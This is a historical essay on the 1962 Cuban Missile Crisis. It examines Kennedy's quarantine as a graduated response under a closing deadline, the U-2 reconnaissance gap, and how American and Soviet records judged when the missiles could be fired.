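# The Cuban Missile Crisis quarantine as a graduated response under a closing deadline

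## The October 1962 crisis and the choice it posed

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was secretly installing in Cuba. An American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the launch sites while they were still under construction, and President John F. Kennedy had to choose a response as more of the missiles became ready to fire. He began with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and kept an air strike in reserve. On 28 October, twelve days after Kennedy learned of the missiles, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a State Department overview, the two superpowers never came closer to nuclear war.

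### The parties and the missiles

Relations between the United States and Cuba had broken down after the revolution that brought Fidel Castro to power. In April 1961 Kennedy allowed a CIA-run force of Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs to try to overthrow Castro, but the landing failed. His administration then began Operation Mongoose, a covert programme with the same aim. In July 1962 Khrushchev and Castro secretly agreed to place Soviet nuclear missiles on the island, where they would deter another invasion.

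Deterrence was probably only part of Khrushchev's reasoning. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) reviews six decades of scholarship on his motives and puts two ahead of the rest, defending Cuba and narrowing the American lead in long-range nuclear weapons. Morgan doubts that either would have been enough alone. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and some of those were not ready for use. It also had more than 500 shorter-range missiles in its western territory that could hit Europe. Moving some of them to Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads able to reach the United States, though the total would still fall far short of the American arsenal. Khrushchev also had a grievance, because the United States had stationed 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border, and another 30 in Italy.

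The crisis involved two types of Soviet missile. The medium-range ballistic missile (MRBM) was the R-12, which Western intelligence called the SS-4. Its range was 1,020 nautical miles, or about 1,900 kilometres, according to minutes of the National Security Council (1962), the president's formal body of senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. Morgan gives a lower figure of 1,770 kilometres. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, MRBMs in Cuba would put much of the eastern United States, including Washington, in danger. The intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM) was the R-14, or SS-5. It could fly about 4,025 kilometres, far enough to hit most of the United States. The MRBMs used mobile launchers, while the IRBMs needed fixed sites, which took longer to build.

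Soviet planners meant to send 36 MRBMs, each with a one-megaton warhead, and 24 IRBMs. The IRBMs were still at sea when the quarantine began, and Khrushchev ordered them home. The shipments also included anti-aircraft missiles, coastal-defence missiles, IL-28 light bombers and four infantry regiments.

American officials used the phrase "offensive weapons" throughout the crisis, but the two governments disagreed about what it covered. Kennedy had publicly distinguished anti-aircraft missiles, which he treated as defensive, from missiles that could strike targets on the ground. The Soviet government had declared on 11 September that all the arms it was sending to Cuba were for defence, as Kennedy later recalled in *Radio and Television Report to the American People*.

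### Course of events

According to a CIA timetable in *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (McAuliffe, ed., 1992), Soviet arms shipments to western Cuban ports began to climb in the last week of July. In a memorandum of 20 August, CIA director John McCone counted 21 ships that had docked in July and 17 more that had docked or were on their way in August. He put the number of Soviet and allied personnel who had arrived since 1 July at between 4,000 and 6,000. Crews unloaded most of the ships under tight security, with Cubans kept out of the port areas.

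The Office of the Historian says the photographs reached the White House on 15 October, but Morgan and the Council on Foreign Relations agree that Kennedy heard the news on the morning of the 16th.

| Date in 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Khrushchev and Castro agree on the deployment, and shipments begin to rise. |
| 4 September | Kennedy warns publicly against placing offensive weapons in Cuba. |
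| 9 September | The first MRBMs reach a Cuban port without American intelligence noticing. |
| 14 October | A U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographs missile sites in western Cuba. Analysts identify the missiles the next day. |
| 16 October | McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, tells Kennedy. A group of about fifteen advisers, later known as the ExComm, starts work that day. |
| 20 October | Kennedy decides to begin with a blockade and to have an air strike ready. |
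| 22 October | Kennedy reveals the missiles in a televised speech and announces the quarantine. |
| 24 October | The quarantine takes effect at 2 p.m. Greenwich time. Some Soviet ships turn back. |
| 27 October | Soviet forces in Cuba shoot down a U-2 and kill its pilot. Kennedy sends Khrushchev terms that night. |
| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that he will dismantle the missiles and remove them. |
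| 20 November | The United States ends the quarantine, after Soviet agreement to take out the IL-28 bombers too. |

### What the quarantine was

The quarantine was much narrower than a blockade, which National Geographic's *Kennedy 'Quarantines' Cuba* defines as preventing all trade and travel in a given area. Kennedy's proclamation of 23 October, the White House's *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962, reprinted by Justia), ordered American forces to stop only certain goods: surface-to-surface missiles, bomber aircraft, bombs, air-to-surface rockets and guided missiles, the warheads for any of these weapons, and the equipment to support or operate them. The secretary of defense could add other classes of materiel. A ship that carried nothing on the list could sail on to Cuba after inspection.

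Accounts differ on why Kennedy avoided the word "blockade". The Office of the Historian gives the legal reason that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, presupposed a state of war. But National Security Council minutes from 21 October describe the two words as having the same legal meaning. They record that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, preferred "quarantine" for political reasons, since it avoided a comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The minutes are better evidence of the participants' motives. Legal convenience may still have mattered, and the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* mentions both world opinion and international law. In practice, the quarantine differed from a blockade in forbidding only a short list of goods.

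The short list also left Kennedy room to escalate. He said at the same meeting that he could impose a total blockade later, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, agreed to proceed in two stages, blocking offensive weapons first and all weapons later if necessary. The next steps after that were an air strike and then an invasion. In a graduated response like this one, a government starts with a limited measure, watches how the rival reacts, and keeps stronger measures ready. The method works only if the first measure leaves the stronger ones usable and gives the rival enough time to back down before the next step.

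Graduated response often goes together with a related idea, coercive diplomacy, which uses threats and limited force, often with concessions, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo an action. Khrushchev could still have kept the missiles in Cuba under the quarantine, so the pressure was meant to make that choice look worse to him than withdrawal.

A government can also take away a rival's capability by force, without the rival's consent, but the quarantine could do this only for missiles still at sea. Khrushchev turned back the ships carrying the IRBMs, and American warships were ready to stop them if he had not. The quarantine could not remove the MRBMs already in Cuba, where soldiers could go on preparing them for launch. Getting those missiles out required persuasion. McNamara explained the plan to Kennedy in roughly these terms on 20 October, saying that the blockade would keep more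 missiles from arriving and that negotiation would then have to secure the removal of those already there. He expected the United States to have to give something up in return, perhaps its own missiles in Turkey and Italy.

An air strike would have directly targeted the weapons already in Cuba, but it too had limits. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured a heavy attack, but he warned Kennedy on the evening of 16 October that bombers would never destroy everything. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, records this warning.

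### The dilemma

At that meeting General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, estimated that the missile sites could be fully operational within two weeks, and said a single missile might be ready much sooner. McNamara argued that beginning with an open political approach to Castro and Khrushchev would almost rule out military action afterwards, because the missiles could become ready to fire during the talks, and attacking them then would be too dangerous. Without the option of force, the talks would also carry less weight.

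The United States faced what can be called a closing deadline, a point after which a response becomes much less effective or much more dangerous because the rival's capability is ready. In Cuba the deadline came at different times for different missiles. By the time Kennedy chose the quarantine, intelligence officers had told him that some MRBMs could already be fired, so the deadline had passed for those. Others were not yet ready, and each one that became ready was likely to make a strike more dangerous. Kennedy pointed out on 20 October that more missiles would become operational during a blockade, and he agreed that the threat was growing every day.

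Moving fast carried a different danger, because an attack meant to remove a nuclear threat could start a nuclear war. McNamara expected that the Joint Chiefs' planned air strike would kill several thousand Russians and, in all probability, lead to an invasion. He did not believe the Soviet Union would accept this without a very major response, and he feared that the United States would then lose control of events and that the crisis would end in general war. Kennedy thought the Soviets might respond in Berlin, where Western garrisons held half a city deep inside East Germany.

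The quarantine did not resolve the dilemma, because Kennedy thought that it, too, might provoke a Soviet blockade of Berlin, and it left the missiles on the island in Soviet hands. It appealed to him because he reasoned that if it began on Sunday, he would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped and could choose his next move accordingly. He asked for the air strike to be ready by about the same time.

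Kennedy had little time to choose largely because of when the missile sites were discovered. Morgan argues that earlier detection, when the sites were barely begun, would have left more time for diplomacy, while with later detection Kennedy might have faced many missiles already installed and working.

### The evidence

Historians can follow the American side of the crisis in unusual detail because Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings. The recordings preserve doubts that a summary would leave out. On the evening of 16 October, Bundy presses Carter on how anyone really knew what these missiles could do. Archivists released the transcripts slowly from the 1980s, with supposedly the last batch in 2004. For the decision of 20 October, historians rely on written minutes that condense about two and a half hours of argument into a few pages of reported speech. The military record is thinner.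 Naftali and Zelikow cite notes made in 1976 from transcripts of the Joint Chiefs' meetings, and the transcripts themselves were apparently destroyed later.

Intelligence reports show what analysts told the president and when, but they need checking. McAuliffe warns that officials wrote many of the CIA papers in haste during the emergency and that some contain mistakes; one of McCone's memoranda has the wrong days of the week. The memoirs require more caution, because Kennedy's aides wrote much of the early history and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, drafted *Thirteen Days* to help his own run for the presidency. Morgan says the popular picture of a heroic president who made the Soviets back down comes from these books.

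Soviet records became available later and only in part. The first documents came out under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s, when American and Soviet veterans of the crisis also began to meet at conferences, and more followed in the 1990s. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has a copy of a cable by the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, about his meeting with Kennedy on 18 October. A Japanese television company obtained the copy from the Russian foreign ministry's archive. Some American files also remained closed. When the institute published *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* in 2012, a major State Department collection and hundreds of documents from the office of the secretary of defense were still unavailable.

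Kennedy's advisers lacked Soviet evidence that emerged only later. On 20 October McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000; Morgan's figure for the middle of that month is about 43,000. American officials also did not learn until 1992 that the Soviet forces had brought nuclear warheads for short-range battlefield weapons. Whether Kennedy chose sensibly has to be judged on the information he had, but any assessment of how close his options came to disaster must include the larger force and the battlefield warheads. According to Morgan, as evidence of the danger has accumulated, historians who once saw an American victory through skilful management now tend to see a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to luck.

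## Finding the missiles and estimating when they could be fired

American analysts identified Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 15 October 1962, 36 days after the first missiles arrived. Most of the government's Soviet experts had not expected the missiles, and for more than six weeks no American aircraft had photographed the part of western Cuba where Soviet troops were installing many of them. Kennedy's advisers then needed to know how soon Soviet crews could fire them, and the estimates kept changing until the crisis ended.

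### The September estimate and McCone's dissent

Since the spring of 1962 the CIA had sent a U-2 over Cuba about twice a month, usually along the length of the island and back. According to a CIA post-mortem held by the National Security Archive, the flight of 5 August probably came just too soon to catch the new Soviet equipment. The agency cancelled a flight on 8 August because of bad weather. The next U-2 flew on 29 August and photographed much of the island. Analysts found eight anti-aircraft missile sites under construction in the western half, according to *Memorandum from McCone, February 27* (1963).

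The sites were for the SA-2, the missile that had brought down an American U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, describes how officials disagreed about their purpose. McCone thought the Soviets were installing the SA-2s "to blind our reconnaissance eye". He had warned of offensive missiles as early as 10 August, and he repeated the warning to Rusk on 21 August and to Kennedy on 22 and 23 August. He argued that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would want to redress the balance. Nearly everyone else thought the SA-2s were there to protect Cuba, since the Soviet Union had already supplied them to other client states. Kennedy was inclined to agree with them.

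On 19 September the United States Intelligence Board, a committee of the intelligence agencies, approved SNIE 85-3-62, a formal estimate of the build-up. The estimate reaffirmed the common view that Moscow would not risk putting surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba. It also presumed that if the Soviets did try, they would first complete the SA-2 defences, which still seemed some weeks from being finished.

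McCone was on his honeymoon in France at the time. The Office of the Historian's *September 1962* lists the cables he exchanged with CIA headquarters about the estimate, but he could not change its conclusions. His reputation did not help, because he was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration and in August had proposed staging a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, later said that McCone would have lost the argument even in Washington, because the agencies and the president's four leading Soviet experts all disagreed with him.

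McCone was right about the missiles but probably wrong about why the SA-2s were there. Holland cites the Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov, who wrote that the SA-2s were there to defend the missiles against air attack and that their crews had orders not to engage reconnaissance aircraft. The estimate's drafters made a related mistake about the order of events. The CIA's *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964), a study that reconstructed the build-up from photographs and other evidence, found that the Soviets had brought in offensive and defensive weapons at the same time. Analysts who expected a finished air defence to be the first sign of danger were therefore mistaken.

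### The gap in U-2 coverage

Even with a wrong forecast, the missiles might have been found sooner if U-2s had kept photographing the whole island. On 5 September, one made a long flight over Cuba, and its pictures showed no missile activity in the central areas where Soviet troops later built sites. Five days later, senior officials restricted the flights.

Two incidents far from Cuba had made Rusk and Bundy nervous. An Air Force U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory for nine minutes on 30 August, and on 9 September a U-2 with a Taiwanese pilot disappeared over China. Rusk feared that losing a U-2 over Cuba would set off demands for an invasion at home and condemnation abroad. Bundy also distrusted the people planning the missions. On 10 September he sent three questions to the committee that chose U-2 targets, including whether any of the planners might want to provoke an incident. Holland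 traces this suspicion to the Bay of Pigs, after which Bundy and Rusk believed that the CIA and the Pentagon had trapped the president.

At a meeting in Bundy's office that evening, the officials replaced one long overflight with four limited missions. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Kennedy approved them the next day. None would cover the western end of the main island, where the Soviets would soon build the San Cristóbal sites.

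The flight the CIA requested might not have covered San Cristóbal either, since the town lies west of Havana. According to McCone's second-hand account of the meeting in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, his deputy Carter asked for a flight around the coasts east of Havana to finish counting the SA-2 sites. A flight along that route in late September might still have found the missiles at Sagua la Grande, near the north coast, where they probably arrived around 25 September.

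Bad weather then stretched four short missions over almost a month. The CIA flew only when forecasters expected less than 25 per cent cloud, because approvals were hard to get and planners did not want to waste one. According to *Memorandum for Mr. McCone from H. Knoche*, cloud completely hid the target when an aircraft flew to the Isle of Pines on 17 September. The first successful flight came on 26 September and covered Banes and Guantánamo, in the far east. The last, on 7 October, passed close to the missile sites in central Cuba, but interpreters saw nothing, presumably because the camera photographed the sites from the side.

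Bad weather explains only part of the gap. In the CIA's *Forecast Weather Over Cuba and Missions Status* (1963), an official objected to a draft sentence that readers could take to mean the weather was bad on thirty of the forty days from 5 September to 14 October. Forecasters had predicted cloud over the whole island on only nine of them. Local cloud could still rule out a particular target on other days, but even in clear weather the approved routes would have kept the aircraft away from San Cristóbal.

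The fear of air defences was reasonable at the time, though the danger in September was smaller than it looked. On 9 October the head of the CIA office that ran the U-2 flights put the odds of losing an aircraft over Cuba at one in six. But an SA-2 site working alone had little chance of hitting a fast, high-flying target, and the Soviets did not connect the sites into a single system until late October. Major-General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the Soviet missile division in Cuba, wrote an after-action report that December, translated in the Digital Archive's *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962). He complained that the air defence units were ready by 1 October but were not allowed to switch on their surveillance radar until 26 October, the day before they shot down a U-2.

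### How the missiles came to light

McCone returned on 24 September and learned how little the aircraft had been covering. At a meeting on 4 October he objected that no one had photographed the centre of Cuba, or its entire western end, for over a month. The officials argued heatedly over whether anyone had imposed limits. Nobody had put a ban in writing, but the CIA had stopped asking for flights that it knew Bundy and Rusk would refuse.

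Meanwhile, CIA officers had received a report from a Cuban agent, dated 7 September, that described "very secret and important work" in the mountains near San Cristóbal and gave coordinates. Two refugees had separately described large missiles heading west from Havana, which fitted the location. The officers doubted that the White House would trust a request from the CIA alone, so they briefed a colonel at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, and asked him to press for a flight.

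On 9 October the administration approved a single quick pass over western Cuba. Cloud and the time needed to train an Air Force pilot on the CIA's version of the U-2 delayed the flight until 14 October, when Major Richard Heyser took 928 pictures in six minutes over an area that no one had photographed for 45 days. Eight cans of film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center just before 10 a.m. the next day, according to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an account from the centre's successor agency. By about four that afternoon the analysts had found the missiles.

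Recognisable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September, so the gap shortened the United States' warning by at most about 27 days. The practical loss was probably smaller, since the flight of 17 September failed and even an unrestricted U-2 would have had to wait for clear skies. If a U-2 had crossed western Cuba on 26 September, and the sky there had been as clear as in the east, analysts would have had their pictures 18 days earlier.

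McCone testified afterwards that flights before the middle of October would probably not have produced definitive pictures. Holland thinks he said this out of loyalty, to support the administration's claim that it had found the missiles as early as it could. The 1964 study tends to support Holland's view. It traces eight missiles from the port of Mariel to the first two San Cristóbal sites by the morning of 18 September, and it finds that Soviet crews made little effort to hide the missiles before the crisis.

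Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, has argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland, like Morgan, is more concerned with the effects of a later discovery, and he puts the margin at as little as a week to ten days. Kennedy actually had only a couple of days before his analysts concluded that some missiles were ready to fire.

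### The joint evaluations

In the first written assessment, a memorandum of 16 October reprinted in the CIA's *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962*, analysts described two probable missile sites and a third encampment, but could not yet tell whether the missiles had a range of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles. Two days later, three specialist bodies covering missiles, atomic energy and photographic interpretation began to issue joint evaluations. The first was the Office of the Historian's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), and a second with the same title followed on 19 October. Numbered supplements ran from *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) on 20 October to *Supplement 9 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) on 28 October.

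At first the analysts used "operational" without defining it. In *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), issued on 21 October, they separated two conditions:

- A site had an emergency operational capability when it could launch some missiles if someone decided to do so.
- A site had a full operational capability when it had reached a steady state of readiness. It could then fire its first load of missiles together within about 6 to 8 hours, and fire again within 4 to 6 hours.

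Each MRBM site had four launchers. The San Cristóbal sites were in the west and the Sagua la Grande sites were in the centre. The analysts expected IRBMs at Guanajay, near Havana, and at Remedios, in the centre.

| Issued in October | Sites | Missiles and launchers | Readiness | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | Two MRBM sites in the west, two IRBM sites near Havana, two newly found sites in the centre | 16 MRBMs, 8 launchers | MRBMs operational now, launch within 18 hours | Perhaps 32 MRBMs ready within a week, IRBMs in December |
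| 19th | Two MRBM sites at San Cristóbal and two at Sagua la Grande, two IRBM sites at Guanajay | 8 missiles and 4 launchers at each San Cristóbal site | San Cristóbal operational now | Sagua la Grande within a week, Guanajay between late November and 30 December |
| 20th, Supplement 1 | The same, plus a suspected site near Remedios | 5 missiles and 3 launchers at San Cristóbal 2 | Emergency launch possible at four MRBM sites in about 8 hours, San Cristóbal 1 possibly at full readiness | San Cristóbal 2 by 25 October, Sagua la Grande by 1 November, Guanajay 1–15 December |
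| 21st, Supplement 2 | At least five regiments on the way to readiness | 40 launchers and at least 80 missiles forecast | Emergency capability possible at several sites | Full capability everywhere as soon as possible |
| 22nd, Supplement 3 | Nine sites | 33 MRBMs, 23 launchers, no IRBMs | No change | No change |
| 24th, Supplement 4 | No new sites | No IRBMs | Two sites later than forecast | San Cristóbal 2 and Sagua la Grande 1 on 25 October, not 22 October |
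| 26th, Supplement 6 | No new sites | No additional missiles | Rapid construction at four MRBM sites | San Cristóbal 2 on 26 October |
| 27th, Supplement 7 | Six MRBM sites, no new sites | 33 MRBMs, no IRBMs | Five of the six MRBM sites at full capability | Sixth MRBM site on 28 October |
| 28th, Supplement 8 | No new sites | 24 MRBM launchers, no IRBMs | All 24 MRBM launchers fully operational | IRBM sites still under construction |

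The most important finding came on the first day, 18 October, when the analysts wrote that the missiles at the two western sites "must be considered operational now". They kept to this judgement on the 19th. On the 20th they widened the warning to four sites, but gave a more reassuring reading of Soviet intentions. Crews at San Cristóbal 2 had left their launchers and missiles bunched together in a field, which made no sense if they were preparing to fire at short notice. The analysts concluded that the Soviets were working urgently to bring every site to full readiness, and that an immediate launch from any of them was not their main aim.

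The analysts revised their forecasts for individual sites both earlier and later. On 20 October they expected Sagua la Grande to reach full readiness by 1 November. They must soon have changed the date for its first site to 22 October, because in the supplement of 24 October they delayed it from the 22nd to the 25th. The forecast for San Cristóbal 2 slipped by the same three days, and then by one more, which the analysts attributed to probable heavy rain in the supplement of 26 October. Even so, the last MRBM site was ready several days before the end of the period the analysts had given on the 20th.

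All of these judgements lagged behind events. The supplement of 27 October, which counted five sites as fully operational, rested mainly on photographs from the 25th. Low-level flights gave good detail of known sites but were a poor way to search for unknown ones, and the analysts noted on the 28th that they had received no suitable high-altitude coverage for five days. They counted 33 missiles, but the Soviets later shipped 42 home, including six for training. The analysts therefore also overstated the second salvo, since firing all 24 launchers twice would have taken 48 missiles.

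### Launch times and missing warheads

The estimates of how long a launch would take differ because analysts assumed crews in different states of preparation. The 18 October estimate of 18 hours applied to field sites that Soviet troops were still improving. Two days later, analysts estimated about 8 hours for an emergency launch of some of the missiles on hand, and the published text does not explain the drop. The later estimate of 6 to 8 hours was for a full first salvo from a finished site.

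Soviet documents known to the CIA by 1964 help to reconcile these numbers. They describe four levels of readiness for MRBM units, each with its own launch time:

- At Readiness 4, the normal state, a launch took 6 to 20 hours, depending on how much of the unit was on site and how long its missiles and nosecones took to prepare.
- At Readiness 3, it took about two and a half hours. The crews were in position, they had joined the nosecones to the missiles, and they had loaded the fuel trucks.
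- At Readiness 2, it took about an hour, with the missiles on their launchers and aimed but without fuel.
- At Readiness 1, with fuelled missiles, it took about half an hour.

The estimates of 18 hours and 8 hours both fall within the range for Readiness 4. An estimate of two and a half to four hours would make sense only for a unit at or near Readiness 3, and the CIA found no sign that any unit in Cuba had reached that stage. Analysts repeatedly measured the canvas-covered loads on the transporters and never found the 13 feet that a nosecone would have added to a missile. On 26 October, crews at Sagua la Grande moved fuel vehicles and missiles without nosecones towards the launchers. The CIA's 1964 study treats this movement as an exercise.

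In estimating every launch time, the analysts also assumed that the crews had nuclear warheads, which nobody could confirm. On 18 October they had no positive evidence of warheads in Cuba but thought it necessary to assume that some could be there. They still had no evidence on the 27th, even though Khrushchev had discussed the subject with an American visitor, William Knox, three days before. On the 28th they again wrote that they had no direct knowledge but thought it prudent to assume that the missiles were armed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, Kennedy asked repeatedly where the warheads were and never received a definite answer.

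By 1964 the CIA still could not say whether warheads had reached the island, even after a longer investigation of the special vans at the missile sites, the storage bunkers and the movements of the freighter *Aleksandrovsk*, the only ship in the build-up to sail from a Soviet Arctic naval port and return to one. The warheads had in fact arrived in time. Statsenko reported that his technicians had finished testing the missile warheads at a central depot by 15 October.

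### Soviet records of readiness

Statsenko's report makes it possible to check the American estimates, at least for the MRBMs. His division had three MRBM regiments, each with eight launchers at two sites. The original plan gave all three until 1 November to become ready, with earlier dates for two of them. He recorded the results by regimental commander:

- Sidorov's regiment, near Sagua la Grande, reached full combat readiness on 20 October, the planned date.
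- Bandilovsky's regiment, in the west, reached it on 25 October, also as planned.
- Solovyov's regiment, also in the west, had one battalion ready on 25 October and the other on 27 October, ahead of the planned date of 1 November.

Statsenko wrote that the division could fire from all 24 launchers by the end of 27 October. American analysts gave the same total on the 28th, so their estimate of when the whole force would be ready was accurate to within a day. They blamed rain for the delay at San Cristóbal 2, and Statsenko likewise wrote that constant downpours held up the engineering work of both western regiments. He also wrote that he sent Bandilovsky extra engineers from 20 to 22 October.

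The Americans were less accurate about the order in which the sites would become ready. On 18 October they regarded the western sites as the immediate threat, and on the 20th they did not expect Sagua la Grande to be fully ready until November. By Statsenko's dates, Sagua la Grande was ready first. The mistake is understandable, because American aircraft had photographed vehicles still arriving there on 17 October. The two governments may also have meant different things by readiness. Bandilovsky's crews might have managed an improvised launch before the 25th, and Statsenko considered them practically ready by the morning of the 23rd, although some engineering work was unfinished.

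His launch times are longer than most of the American estimates. The central depot was 110 kilometres from Solovyov's regiment, 150 from Bandilovsky's and 480 from Sidorov's, and fuelling equipment was in short supply. The two western regiments needed 14 to 16 hours to prepare a launch. Sidorov's needed 24 hours until a convoy took its warheads to the launch area on the night of 26–27 October, and 10 hours after that. The American estimate of 18 hours was therefore closer to the actual preparation times on 20 October than the 8-hour estimate that soon replaced it. The analysts could not allow for the journey from the depot because they did not know where the warheads were.

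Statsenko's report calls for some caution because he was describing his own division's performance to his superiors and had reason to stress that it had met its deadlines. The two English translations also differ on which battalion became ready on 27 October. The Digital Archive's version names Sidorov's first battalion, while *Report of Major-General Igor Demyanovich Statsenko, Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (Statsenko, 2022) names Solovyov's. The second reading must be right, since both versions say elsewhere that Sidorov's regiment was fully ready a week earlier.

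In its 1964 study, the CIA was more sceptical about the force's readiness. Its analysts thought crews could have launched some missiles from all six sites by 28 October, but doubted that the Soviet Union could have counted on the division for a fully effective, coordinated strike. They had seen trucks at a port on the 27th still loading oxidiser, which the missiles burned with their fuel, and roads and launch pads remained unfinished. Statsenko's complaints about equipment lend some support to these doubts. On 24 October he had to order two regiments, one of them 480 kilometres away, to send fuelling vehicles to the third, which did not have enough.

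### The deadlines, and which had passed on 20 October

Five closing deadlines bore on Kennedy's decision of 20 October.

| Deadline | American estimate during the crisis | Soviet records and later American analysis | On 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emergency launch | Possible by 18 October | First regiment fully ready on 20 October, with 24 hours needed to launch | Passed |
| Full readiness of all MRBMs | By 1 November, later changed to 28 October | 27 October | Still ahead |
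| Completion of the IRBM sites | December | Mid-November to mid-December for the three known sites | Still ahead |
| Effective camouflage of the sites | Under way by 26 October and improving by 28 October | Mostly after 22 October | Still ahead |
| Last day for an air strike | No agreed date | No fixed date | Open to dispute |

The IRBM deadline was the most distant, though it may have been closer than Kennedy's advisers believed. On 20 October the analysts expected the Guanajay sites to be ready between 1 and 15 December. The 1964 study estimates that crews could have made an emergency launch from the first site by about 12 November if they had had missiles. Soviet planners had set an even earlier date, 7 November, for their first IRBM battalion, but Statsenko reported that construction was clearly behind schedule and that the installation teams had spent a month without equipment. The IRBMs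 were still at sea, so theirs was the only deadline that the United States could eliminate by stopping ships.

Camouflage mattered because pilots could attack only what reconnaissance had found. The CIA concluded in 1964 that the Soviets had hardly tried to hide the sites from the air. Statsenko's account suggests that they did try but lacked the means. The troops moved the missiles only at night, wearing Cuban uniforms and using decoy convoys, but the launch areas were hard to conceal. The palm groves covered about a sixteenth of the ground beneath them, and the camouflage nets were the wrong colour for Cuba. The ground was too wet for dugouts, so the troops lived in conspicuous tent camps.

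Soviet concealment improved after Kennedy announced the quarantine on 22 October. Crews covered equipment with canvas and began to disperse it, and by the 28th American analysts found the camouflage more effective. On the 24th Statsenko's staff decided to look for new launch areas in case of an air attack, and they were still preparing the move when Moscow ordered the withdrawal. The announcement had given the Soviets a reason to make the sites harder to hit, and each day of the quarantine gave them more time to do it.

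The last feasible date for a strike depended on how much risk the president would accept. On 16 October, according to Carter's notes in the CIA's collection, McNamara said that any open military action must come before any missiles became operational. By that rule, the time for a strike ran out on 18 October, two days before Kennedy chose the quarantine. Kennedy did not treat the rule as final, since he kept the air strike in reserve.

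He had some reason to keep the option. A crew that needs 8 or 18 hours to launch cannot fire back during a surprise raid, so a site could be operational in the analysts' sense and still be open to attack. The danger came from missiles that the raid missed, whose crews might have hours to fire them afterwards. Kennedy's advisers were divided over whether to attack before more sites became ready.

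## Weighing an air strike against a quarantine

On 16 October Kennedy's advisers talked mainly about how large an air strike to launch. Only McNamara set out a blockade as a first step, and he admitted that it did not look very acceptable until one considered the alternatives. Kennedy chose it four days later, after several advisers had changed their positions.

### The options on 16 October

At first, Rusk thought the United States could either destroy the bases in a quick surprise attack or mount a propaganda campaign heavy enough to make the Soviets withdraw. Carter's notes of the morning meeting, in the CIA's *Crisis*, describe Rusk as deeply troubled and not firm in any of his proposals.

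By the evening Rusk was also interested in splitting Castro from Moscow, though he put the odds of success at perhaps one in a hundred. Under the State Department's plan, recorded in the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), an intermediary would tell Castro that the Soviets had exposed him to attack and might trade him away for gains in Berlin. Castro would then have 24 hours to show that he was getting them out. Kennedy doubted the message would achieve much, and Rusk conceded that Castro might use the time to move anti-aircraft weapons up to the missiles. Officials also considered a deal with Castro and a summit with Khrushchev, but objected in the Office of the Historian's *First State Strategic Paper, undated* that Americans were in no mood for a deal and would not fully support a president who talked without acting first.

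Kennedy and Bundy were drawn to a strike on the missiles alone. Bundy thought it would match the offence, since the United States would be doing only what it had repeatedly warned it would do. The Office of the Historian's *Standing Committee Paper, undated* describes one plan for 50 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), with the attack expected to be over in minutes. The Joint Chiefs preferred no military action at all to a strike this limited. It would use up the advantage of surprise and leave Cuba's MiG fighters and bombers free to hit back at Florida, which had almost no defence against low-flying aircraft.

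Taylor therefore wanted a wider strike. On 16 October he proposed two or three days of photography, followed by an attack on every weapon in Cuba that threatened the United States. He estimated that there were about 200 targets. McNamara described a larger version that included airfields, radar and anti-aircraft sites and would take 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. He thought an attack that large might set off a Cuban uprising, which American troops would then have to support.

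McNamara estimated that an invasion would need from 90,000 to more than 150,000 troops. Taylor, whose war plan called for a quarter of a million Americans in all, opposed invading at this stage because it would tie down forces the United States might need for Berlin.

McNamara's own proposal was to watch Cuba openly and continuously, search every ship and remove any offensive weapons, and warn Khrushchev that the United States would answer any sign of a launch from Cuba with a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. He thought the missiles were a political problem rather than a military one. When Bundy asked how much they changed the strategic balance, McNamara said the Chiefs' answer was "substantially" and his own was "not at all".

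How much danger the missiles added affected the choice, because the less they added, the longer the United States could live with them while it tried other measures. In *Paper prepared by Sorensen, October 16*, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's special counsel, also asked how many Soviet missiles were already aimed at the United States and how much difference one more complex would make. Kennedy agreed that the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities, but he had said publicly that he would not accept such missiles in Cuba, and he thought that doing nothing after that would increase the risks.

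### The case for striking first

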